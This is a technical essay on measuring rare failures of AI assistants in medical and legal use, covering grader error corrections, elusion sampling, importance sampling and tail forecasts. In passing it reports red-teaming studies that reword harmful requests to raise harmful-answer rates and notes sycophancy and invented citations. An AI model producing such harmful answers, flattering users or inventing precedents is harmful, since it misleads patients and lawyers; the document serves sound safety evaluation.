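The best recent figure for medicine is a miss rate of about 10%. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on letters to cancer patients in which experts had marked errors. Depending on the model and its instructions, the graders caught between 13% and 90% of harmful errors. The best grader missed 10% of major or critical errors (95% interval 5% to 18%) but raised many false alarms. A version of the same model that reasoned before answering raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the errors.

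*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a grader built for one narrow task, checking answers to patients' questions about surgery at the Mayo Clinic. On 1,285 exchanges, it flagged 90.2% of the responses that physicians considered incorrect and passed 94.6% of the correct ones. These rates are close to those of the grader in the example, but "incorrect" here covers much more than dangerous answers.

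Language models that grade outputs find omissions far harder to catch than added or altered text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared clinical notes with copies that contained one planted error. Eight grader designs gave the faulty copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when text was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. On single notes, the best of the designs that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of perfect ones, so a flag was weak evidence of an omission. Asking the model to list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note raised detection to 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning, so stronger settings might do better. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a panel of language models could match physicians at checking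 specific facts.

Many published sensitivities are calculated from very few failures. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a grader caught all of the roughly eight answers that clinicians considered unsafe in a set of 120. A grader with a true sensitivity of only 69% would catch all eight 5% of the time. The grader in the paper also flagged 44% of all answers, so only 15% of its flags were correct, the same share as in the example.

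Legal studies more often report how well graders agree with experts than how many errors they miss. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate that, on questions about statutes, a grader with the official answer caught about 97% of wrong answers and passed 85% of right ones. Graders seem to perform worse without a clear reference answer. *LegalScope* (2026) found that automated scores matched reviewers' scores well on exam questions, but on answers about real cases their correlation with two practising lawyers' scores was only 0.31. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German law, the correlation for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 on answers written by people to 0.62 on answers written by models, the kind a vendor needs to grade.

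For finance, Yen and colleagues compared their grader's verdicts with 408 expert annotations. The grader agreed with 92% of them, or 88% when passes and fails counted equally. It had a reference solution and judged whole criteria, which is easier than finding an unmarked error in a long document. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents. GPT-4o found 57% of the reasoning errors, such as a growth figure that contradicts a table, but only 28% of its reports were correct. People found 44%, and 85% of their reports were correct. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. However, the researchers also used GPT-4o to write and filter the errors, which gave it an advantage.

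That human result is a reason not to treat expert labels as the truth. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites another study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. At best, the corrections described below recover the failure rate that experts would have found, so the experts need enough time and the right reference material.

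A grader may also notice an error without counting it. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from graders that had passed a record as safe. In nine of them, the grader acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a more extreme case in a company's food-ordering agent. In 114 of 220 test conversations, the grader wrote a note about a mishandled cart or order confirmation. Its rubric had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The harness then passed all 220 conversations, because its final verdict didn't use the grader's scores. Before a vendor trusts a clean report, it should put a few known failures through the whole harness and check that they appear in the final count.

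### Correcting the count for grader error

A vendor that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flagged share to the failure rate. Let $\pi$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The grader flags a share $s$ of the failures and a share $1-c$ of everything else, so the flagged rate is

$$f=s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)=(s+c-1)\pi+(1-c).$$

Solving for the failure rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

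$$\pi=\frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

In the example, this is $(0.0585+0.95-1)/(0.90+0.95-1)=0.0085/0.85$, or exactly 1%.

The correction requires the vendor to know the specificity very precisely. If the vendor believes the specificity is 94% when it is really 95%, the formula gives $-0.0015/0.84$, a failure rate of −0.18%. If it believes 96%, the formula gives 2.2%. A much larger error in sensitivity has little effect, since assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 1.1%. Negative rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalogue for which specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a harness flags nothing, as theirs did, the correction can't recover the true rate.

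An honest interval therefore has to include the uncertainty about the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0}+\pi^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs graded automatically, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of acceptable outputs and failures used to measure the grader's accuracy. Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 acceptable answers and 100 failures for this purpose. The corrected estimate is then 1% plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, which means the vendor can't tell a failure rate of 2.5% from one near zero. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity, so most of any further labels should go to acceptable answers.

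Ignoring the grader's errors gives an interval of 5.7% to 6.0%, which is narrow but doesn't contain the true rate. In simulations with a weaker grader, Lee and colleagues also found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, while corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

Reusing a grader's accuracy figures from an earlier version of the product is also risky. Suppose a new candidate writes longer answers and the grader's specificity on them falls from 95% to 94%. If the vendor still assumes 95%, an unchanged failure rate of 1% will appear to have risen to 2.2%. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much accuracy can vary using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect grader has a J of 1 and a useless one has a J of 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on answers from one model and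 0.38 on answers from another. In his tests, using the same accuracy figures for both models could produce a confident verdict that the worse model was better. He recommends measuring and reporting J separately for each model. A high J is not enough when failures are rare, though, because the grader in the example has a J of 0.85 and still gives the wide interval above.

### Combining many automated grades with a few expert labels

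*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the grader's failure rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. An expert labels a random sample of the outputs, and the vendor measures how much the grader overcounts or undercounts failures in that sample. Suppose a pharmacist labels 2,000 of the 100,000 answers and finds 20 failures. The grader flags 117 of the same answers, including 18 of the 20 failures, so it overcounts by 97, or 4.85 percentage points. Subtracting this from the grader's overall flagged rate of 5.85% gives an estimated failure rate of 1%.

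The estimate is right on average however biased the grader is, because the expert's sample measures the bias directly. But the measured bias has its own random error, and with a grader that raises many false alarms this error is large. A refined version, often called PPI++, therefore gives the grader an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi=\bar y+\lambda\,(f_{\text{all}}-f_{\text{labelled}}).$$

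Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate the expert found, $f_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of the same sample that the grader flagged, and $f_{\text{all}}$ is the share of the remaining outputs that it flagged. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the basic method, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves the grader out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight $\lambda$ fixed in advance. In the example the best weight is about 0.15, so each extra flag counts as roughly 0.15 of a failure, which is close to the chance that a flagged output is a real failure.

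Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived variance formulas for these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. We can use them to calculate each method's *effective sample size*, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines as the number of expert labels that would give an equally narrow interval without any grader. The table shows this size for each method, given 2,000 randomly chosen labels and a grader with 90% sensitivity.

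| Method | Worth of 2,000 labels at 95% specificity | At 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 290 | 7,700 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 400 | 9,000 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 2,300 | 9,700 |

At 95% specificity, both simpler methods do much worse than expert labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better, but hardly by enough to justify the extra work. At 99.9%, all three methods make each expert label worth about four or five. Lee and colleagues show that automated grading helps most when about half of the outputs fail, so rare failures are close to the worst case for it. With their correction, none of the seven graders they tested would have beaten human labels alone on a comparison of chatbots, even though the rates there were not extreme, but one did on an easier test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which tests whether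 a failure rate is below a set limit, likewise found that its method beats direct human testing only when the grader is accurate enough.

Chen and colleagues proved that basic prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference needs expert labels from the same mix of outputs as the test. If the vendor has only an old labelled set with a different failure rate, such as 10%, prediction-powered inference will be biased, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid if the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Fiedler's results suggest that this is a strong assumption. For a release decision, it is safer to label a fresh random sample of the candidate's own answers.

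All these intervals assume that estimates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the experts find only two or three failures. A vendor should publish the counts behind its estimate, including how many failures the experts found, so that a hospital can see how much evidence supports it.

### Searching the outputs that passed

The most direct way to find what a grader missed is to have experts read some of the outputs it passed. Lawyers run the same kind of check, called an *elusion test*, when they search a company's files for documents they must hand to the other side. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* defines the test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review.

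In the example, the grader passed 94,150 answers, including 100 critical failures. A random sample of 1,000 passed answers has roughly a 35% chance of containing no failures. By the rule of three, if the sample contains none, up to 0.3% of all passed answers, or about 280, could still be failures. Since the grader caught 900, its sensitivity could be as low as 76%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure, the pharmacist would have to read about 2,800 passed answers.

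A court record on FindLaw shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample can be when failures are rare. In a lawsuit between Deal Genius and O2COOL, one side sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its search had set aside, and found two that it should have handed over. Scaling up gives about 490 missed documents, but the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 1,800. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes another case, in which a judge ordered a sample of about 2,400 to achieve a margin of error of two percentage points. In a set of 590,706 documents, that margin would be nearly 12,000 documents, which is too wide to reveal much about rare misses.

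A low failure rate among passed outputs can also make a poor grader look good. If the grader caught only half of the 1,000 failures, 0.5% of the answers it passed would be failures. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected, as well as those the search set aside.

This is also a much better use of the pharmacist's 2,000 labels than choosing answers at random. Suppose she reads 1,000 flagged and 1,000 passed answers. She can expect about 154 failures among the flagged ones and one among the passed ones. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all answers gives

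$$0.0585\times0.154+0.9415\times0.001\approx0.0099.$$

By the standard formula for stratified sampling, these labels give an estimate as precise as about 7,100 random ones would, even at 95% specificity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a finer version for online platforms, which gives items with higher risk scores a greater chance of being sampled and then corrects for the unequal chances. The sample of passed answers is still the weak point. If it happens to contain three failures instead of one, the estimated number of missed failures rises from 94 to 282.

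### When the grader shares the system's mistakes

Suppose regulators lower the maximum dose of a drug, but most web pages still give the old figure. A candidate model that learned from those pages recommends a dose that is now too high, and a grader that learned from the same pages does not flag the error. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a grader can give high marks to errors that its whole family of models fails to recognise.

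Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. Choosing a grader from another developer should therefore help, but perhaps less with each generation of models.

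As with the separately written programs, adding more graders helps little if they miss the same failures. Two graders that each miss 100 of the 1,000 failures would together miss about ten if their misses were independent, and 100 if they missed the same ones. If a flag from either grader counted and their false alarms were independent, using both would also nearly double the false alarms, from 4,950 to about 9,650. In Ghafouri's experiment, the best single model flagged a share of faulty records 81 percentage points higher than its share of correct ones. Combining all six models raised that gap only to about 85 points, because their errors largely overlapped. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that models with a consistent shared error agree with each other, so looking for disagreement won't reveal it. Giving the grader the current drug reference would help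 in the dosing example, because the grader would no longer have to rely on what it learned in training.

Graders can also share a preference for a style of writing. In Pakull and colleagues' study, all six graders chose model-written discharge summaries over human-written ones more often than the experts did. Self-preference doesn't fully explain this, since other graders favoured the model-written summaries more strongly than the model that wrote them did.

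### Planting errors to test the grader

At a failure rate of 1%, an expert would have to label about 10,000 random answers to find 100 failures for measuring sensitivity. Planting errors takes much less expert time. A pharmacist takes 300 answers she has confirmed are acceptable, changes one thing in each, such as moving a decimal point or deleting the instruction to call an ambulance, and runs the grader on each version separately. Ghafouri scores a grader by subtracting the share of correct versions it flags from the share of faulty versions it flags. A grader that flags everything scores zero, although its sensitivity is 100%. Ghafouri also tested harmless changes, such as reordering fields, to check that the graders were not just reacting to edited text.

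The vendor has to check that each planted error really is an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes failed, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. The vendor also has to check the correct versions. In the same paper, an audit by language models found at least one material discrepancy with the recorded consultation in all 98 clinician-written notes intended as references.

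Results should be reported separately for each type of error. Suppose a grader catches 98% of planted dose errors and 40% of planted omissions. If the planted errors are split evenly between the two types, its overall sensitivity is 69%. But if four fifths of the candidate's real failures are omissions, its sensitivity in practice is about 52%, and a vendor relying on the 69% figure would badly underestimate how many failures the grader had missed.

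Errors planted by a simple rule, such as misplaced decimal points, may not reveal blind spots that the grader shares with the candidate, because they don't reflect what either model gets wrong. A better test uses real failures that experts found without the grader's help. The vendor could collect 100 from its candidate and 100 of similar type and severity from another developer's system, and run the grader on all of them. If the grader misses 30 of the candidate's failures and 10 of the other system's, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The candidate's failures might still be harder to spot, so an unrelated grader should check both sets too. If the unrelated grader misses about the same number in each, the first grader probably shares some of the candidate's mistakes. Matching the types of error is important because Ghafouri's graders at first seemed to favour records from their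 own model family, but the difference disappeared once she accounted for the type of error.

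## Estimating failures too rare to count

Even a perfect grader can only label failures that the test has produced. Suppose a lawyer asks a legal research assistant for a precedent on a point that no court has decided. The assistant correctly answers that there is none 9,999 times in 10,000. The other time, it *hallucinates* (presents something invented as fact) and cites a case that doesn't exist. A vendor that asks the question 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing only correct answers.

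The simplest remedy is to ask many more times. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of their 313 harmful requests. With Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model they tested, 99.5% of the requests got at least one harmful answer, compared with 16.6% when the model always chose the most probable token. The method required more than three million answers per model, and even 10,000 answers per request give poor estimates of the smallest risks.

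### What repeated sampling can measure

A vendor that draws $k$ answers to a question with query risk $Q$ can expect $kQ$ failures, and the standard error of its estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{kQ}$ of the true value. Ten failures in 10,000 answers give an estimated query risk of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. The vendor needs about 100 failures to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true value. That takes a million answers if the query risk is one in 10,000, and 100 million if it is one in a million. If 10,000 answers contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the query risk is still about three in 10,000, by the rule of three.

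Repeating a question also gives information only about that question. Suppose the assistant always invents a precedent for one question in 1,000 and never does for the rest. A test of 2,000 questions has a 14% chance of including none of the questions that trigger the failure, and asking each question 10,000 times doesn't change that. A vendor that can collect only 10,000 answers and wants the overall failure rate should ask 10,000 different questions once each rather than 1,000 questions ten times each. Repetition is more useful for finding out which questions are dangerous, or when the vendor has few real questions to ask.

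### Drawing answers from a version that fails more often

*Importance sampling* produces more failures from the same number of answers. The vendor draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. The weight is the probability that the tested model would give exactly that answer, divided by the probability that the altered version would. Angell and colleagues estimate the query risk of a question $c$ as

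$$\hat Q(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i;c),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the altered version's answers, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of an answer under the tested and altered versions, and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the legal assistant can give only three answers to the lawyer's question. It can say there is no precedent, or it can invent one of two cases. The vendor draws 100 answers from the altered version and happens to get each of the three exactly as often as expected.

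| Answer | Probability, tested model | Probability, altered version | Weight | Number drawn | Sum of failure weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precedent | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50 | 0 |
| Invented case A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.00027 | 30 | 0.008 |
| Invented case B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.002 |

The failure weights add up to 0.010. Dividing this sum by 100 gives 0.0001, the correct query risk of one in 10,000. The standard error is about 12% of that value, and ordinary sampling would need about 750,000 answers to be as precise.

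Savings are much smaller in practice because real answers are much longer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its weight is a product of hundreds of ratios. If the tested model is 5% more likely than the altered version to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A few answers with such large weights can then dominate the estimate.

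Angell and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the altered version close to the tested model. They blended the token probabilities of the two, and could also let the tested model finish an answer that the altered version started. Tokens that the tested model adds have a ratio of exactly one, so they don't change the weight. A stronger alteration produces more failures but more variable weights, so the researchers chose the strength using a tenth of the requests, then used the same altered version for all the requests.

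### Results for harmful requests and hallucinations

Importance sampling needed 500 to 1,000 answers to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a query risk of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison any request for which 10,000 ordinary answers had contained no failure, since they had nothing to check those estimates against. These are the requests for which a vendor would most want evidence. Their method also produced extremely low figures, such as a query risk of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. A vendor shouldn't rely on that figure, because nobody can check it by ordinary sampling.

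In a more encouraging check, the researchers had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways that kept essentially the same harmful meaning. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk of each wording and picked the riskiest one for each request. For 100 requests, they then sampled 100 ordinary answers each to the original and the selected rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings, so the estimates were clearly useful for finding riskier wordings.

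The hallucination test used 20 leading questions, including one about the mating habits of a fictional tree-dwelling octopus. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for invented content and for coherence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if it scored at least 50 on both. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size tried. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, because sycophantic answers were much rarer than hallucinations on these questions.

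The hallucination result is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers chose leading questions because ordinary ones would have produced too few hallucinations to check the method. They didn't test the harder case of an invented precedent in one of 10,000 ordinary legal answers.

### Failures that the altered version misses

For the estimate to be right on average, the altered version must be able to produce every failure that the tested model can, though in theory any probability above zero is enough. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) points out that the estimate can still vary more than an estimate from ordinary sampling.

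Suppose the altered version invents case B in half of its answers but invents case A only once in 10,000. Case A accounts for four fifths of the tested model's hallucinations. In 99% of tests, none of the 100 answers from the altered version will include case A, and the vendor will estimate a query risk of one in 50,000, a fifth of the true value. In the other 1%, case A will appear with a weight of 0.8, and the estimate will be about 80 times too high. These errors average out over many tests, but the vendor runs only one. In most tests, the 100 answers will contain about 50 failures with nearly equal weights, so the vendor will see nothing wrong.

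Importance sampling doesn't reduce the damage from false alarms either. In the first example, each correct answer has a weight of 2. If the grader wrongly flags one of the 50 correct answers, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 2%, or 200 times the true value. The vendor should have an expert check every flagged answer that has a large weight. There are usually few of these.

The method needs token probabilities from both versions, including the tested model's probability for text it didn't write. If the assistant searches a legal database, the vendor also has to give both versions the same search results or account for how their searches differ. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the formula to longer conversations and to models that reason before answering, but tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason first.

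### Other ways to reach rare answers

Several other teams published methods in 2026, and the largest gains in efficiency came from training the altered version specifically for the failure. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a copy of the model to make the event more common, while monitoring the weights to keep them from becoming too uneven. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation used for training.

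The estimates were still only modestly precise. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged across events. The researchers used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and chose events whose probability they could establish independently, such as whether a particular token appears, which is much easier to define and grade than a hallucination.

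Yang and colleagues also point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure to build the altered version. A vendor can easily collect examples of hallucinations, but it might have none of an unusual failure.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the tested model with a failure-prone version in different proportions and measure how often each blend fails. Their method does not use weights. In their data, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the tested model rose. For example, if blends that are 50%, 70% and 90% tested model fail 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, respectively, extending the line to 100% gives a failure rate of about 0.03%.

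They tested this on harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to separate the requests it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would never answer. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. But this test measures how well the method ranks requests, and a method can rank them correctly while getting every rate wrong by a factor of ten. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew directly from the failure-prone version, without the blending that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights under control.

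Two more approaches work mainly with the tested model itself. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many answers at once and periodically shifts effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure. It chooses them using signals from inside the model. Because every token comes from the tested model, the vendor doesn't have to build an altered version.

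In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start with a complete answer, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. They keep or reject each rewrite by a rule that favours unusual answers, then correct for this preference when they calculate probabilities. They used the method to estimate how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. With about as many tokens as ordinary sampling, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. Some of the estimates for the rarest text still changed considerably when they ran the process for longer, and the researchers expect these to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

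The method of Dorman and colleagues also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failure. Readability can be scored this way, but whether a cited case exists is a yes-or-no question. *SCARCE* (2026) addresses a similar problem in an older technique, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. For a one-in-100,000 event, the older technique needs about 100,000 samples instead of ten million. An expert normally has to define the steps, but *SCARCE* learns them from data. Because it uses the same samples to set the steps and estimate their probabilities, an unlucky early step affects the rest of the calculation.

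### Searching for rare questions

Much of this work goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which dealt with rare inputs rather than rare answers. Using small models that always choose the most probable next token, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would lead to a particular token when that was too rare to find by sampling. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and weighted them by how likely they were to occur. Another fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extended it into the tail. Both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and the search methods did better overall.

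The search methods looked worse in later work on the same benchmark. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) looked at tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true probabilities came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. The method that fitted a distribution avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's new method, which divides the event into steps inside the model, gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

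The best method depended on how much more an underestimate mattered than an overestimate. When a tenfold error counted about the same in either direction, the new method usually performed best. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tended to overestimate did better. A vendor deciding whether to release a product in medicine or law has good reason to prefer a method that errs on the high side, because an underestimate may lead to somebody being hurt, while an overestimate may delay the product.

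A vendor can apply the same idea to whole questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) repeatedly adjusts the mix of test questions towards the kinds that fail most often, then weights each result to reflect how common that kind of question is in real use. Suppose questions about obscure tribunals make up 2% of a legal assistant's traffic, and the vendor makes them half of a 2,000-question test. Each failure on them has a weight of $0.02/0.5$, or 0.04. If the test finds five such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is $5\times0.04/2{,}000$, or one in 10,000. The calculation is the same as for strata when the groups are fixed, but here the software looks for the risky groups itself.

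The method also includes some questions from ordinary traffic, which limits the error in the estimate if the search concentrates on the wrong groups. If a fifth of the questions come from ordinary traffic, no failure can have a weight above five. The vendor still has to know how common each kind of question is, which is difficult for questions written by software.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

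All of these methods need some way to produce the failure. Jones and colleagues instead measure how close each test question comes to failing and forecast how risky the worst question will be among a much larger number. They convert the query risk $p$ of each question to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher risk. For the ten questions with the highest scores, they plot the logarithm of the share of questions at or above each score, and fit a straight line $\log S=a\psi+b$. The highest score to expect among $n$ questions is then the one that a share $1/n$ of questions exceed, which is

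$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Suppose a vendor tests 1,000 questions. The query risk is one in a million at the top 1% of questions and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. For simplicity, the line in this example goes through only these two points.

| Share of questions at least this risky | $-\log p$ | Score $\psi$ | Query risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Measured |
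| 0.1% | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 0.01% | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 0.001% | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Each tenfold step to rarer questions adds 0.405 to the score, which is the same as dividing $-\log p$ by 1.5. The worst of 100,000 questions would therefore have a query risk of about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst question in the test. The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 100%, whereas a straight line through the ordinary logarithms would give 1%, then 100%, then impossible values above that.

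The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict floods larger than any on record. For many common distributions, the highest values become rarer in a way that makes this plot nearly straight. Angell and colleagues use a simpler forecast that doesn't need the line. If 1% of test questions have a query risk above some threshold, the chance that 100 new questions include at least one above it is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. This forecast worked well when they divided 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a set of new questions, but it can't forecast risks higher than any in the test.

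### How often the forecasts were right

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous information about 19 substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

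The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The method gives no margin of error, so a vendor can't tell which group a single forecast belongs to.

Most of these tests also replaced query risk with the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes only a single pass through the model to calculate. For the legal assistant, this would mean measuring the probability of one invented case and ignoring the others it might invent. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 or 500 answers per request and looked for a keyword anywhere in each answer. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. However, that many samples can only measure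 fairly high risks, so this result doesn't show that the method works for risks near one in a million.

### A kind of question missing from the test

Suppose one question in 20,000 concerns a tribunal whose decisions are missing from the assistant's database, and the assistant nearly always answers such questions by inventing a decision. A test of 1,000 questions has a 95% chance of containing no such question. The line through the ten highest scores might then give an estimate of 1.7% for the worst query risk among 100,000 questions, even though about five of them would have a risk close to 100%.

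Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, make this objection and show that no forecaster can avoid it if common questions carry little information about rare ones. They also used toxic-marked prompts from real users, taken from WildChat, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

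These results seem to conflict with those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the difference to how the method fits its line. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is rarer than that on average. This usually raises the forecast, but a curved tail or a missing kind of question can lower it by more.

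One proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst risks become easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen. But the training set contained the rare kind of attack that the small test sets usually lacked, so the method wouldn't help with kinds of questions nobody has thought of. A vendor that used it would also have to test the retrained model as a new release candidate.

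A vendor might hope to check from its own data whether the line should be straight, but this takes far more data than the forecast itself. The apparent difference in tail shape that Zhou found with 2,000 prompts almost disappeared with 30,000, although a standard test of how well the fitted curve matched the data had raised no objection to the smaller sample. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two tails requires at least

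$$n\ge\frac{15.7}{\Delta^2}$$

outputs above the chosen threshold from each, when both tails are close to the shape that Jones and colleagues assume. A difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 such outputs, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold marks the top 5%. A difference of 0.05 takes about 125,600 prompts.

Jones and colleagues assume a tail shape instead of estimating it, so Zhou's result doesn't directly refute the forecasts. But the same theory suggests that ten scores would estimate the shape only to within about 0.6 in either direction, so they are far too few to show whether the assumption holds.

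A vendor could reasonably use such a forecast as a warning. If the worst question in next month's traffic is forecast to have a query risk of 20%, the vendor should look for that question before release. A forecast of one in a million gives the vendor little information about kinds of question that were not in the test.

### Testing a model through an outside provider

Many firms that sell legal or clinical assistants don't run the underlying model themselves. They send each question to a provider's computers and get back an answer, sometimes with the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. With only this access, they can't use most of the methods above.

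| Method | What it needs | Usable through a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Many answers to each question | Yes |
| Weighted choice of questions (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*) | A known mix of questions | Yes |
| Line through the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Query risks for the ten riskiest questions | Only if those risks are measurable |
| Rewriting parts of answers (Dorman and colleagues) | A gradual score and a model that can continue a partial answer | Sometimes |
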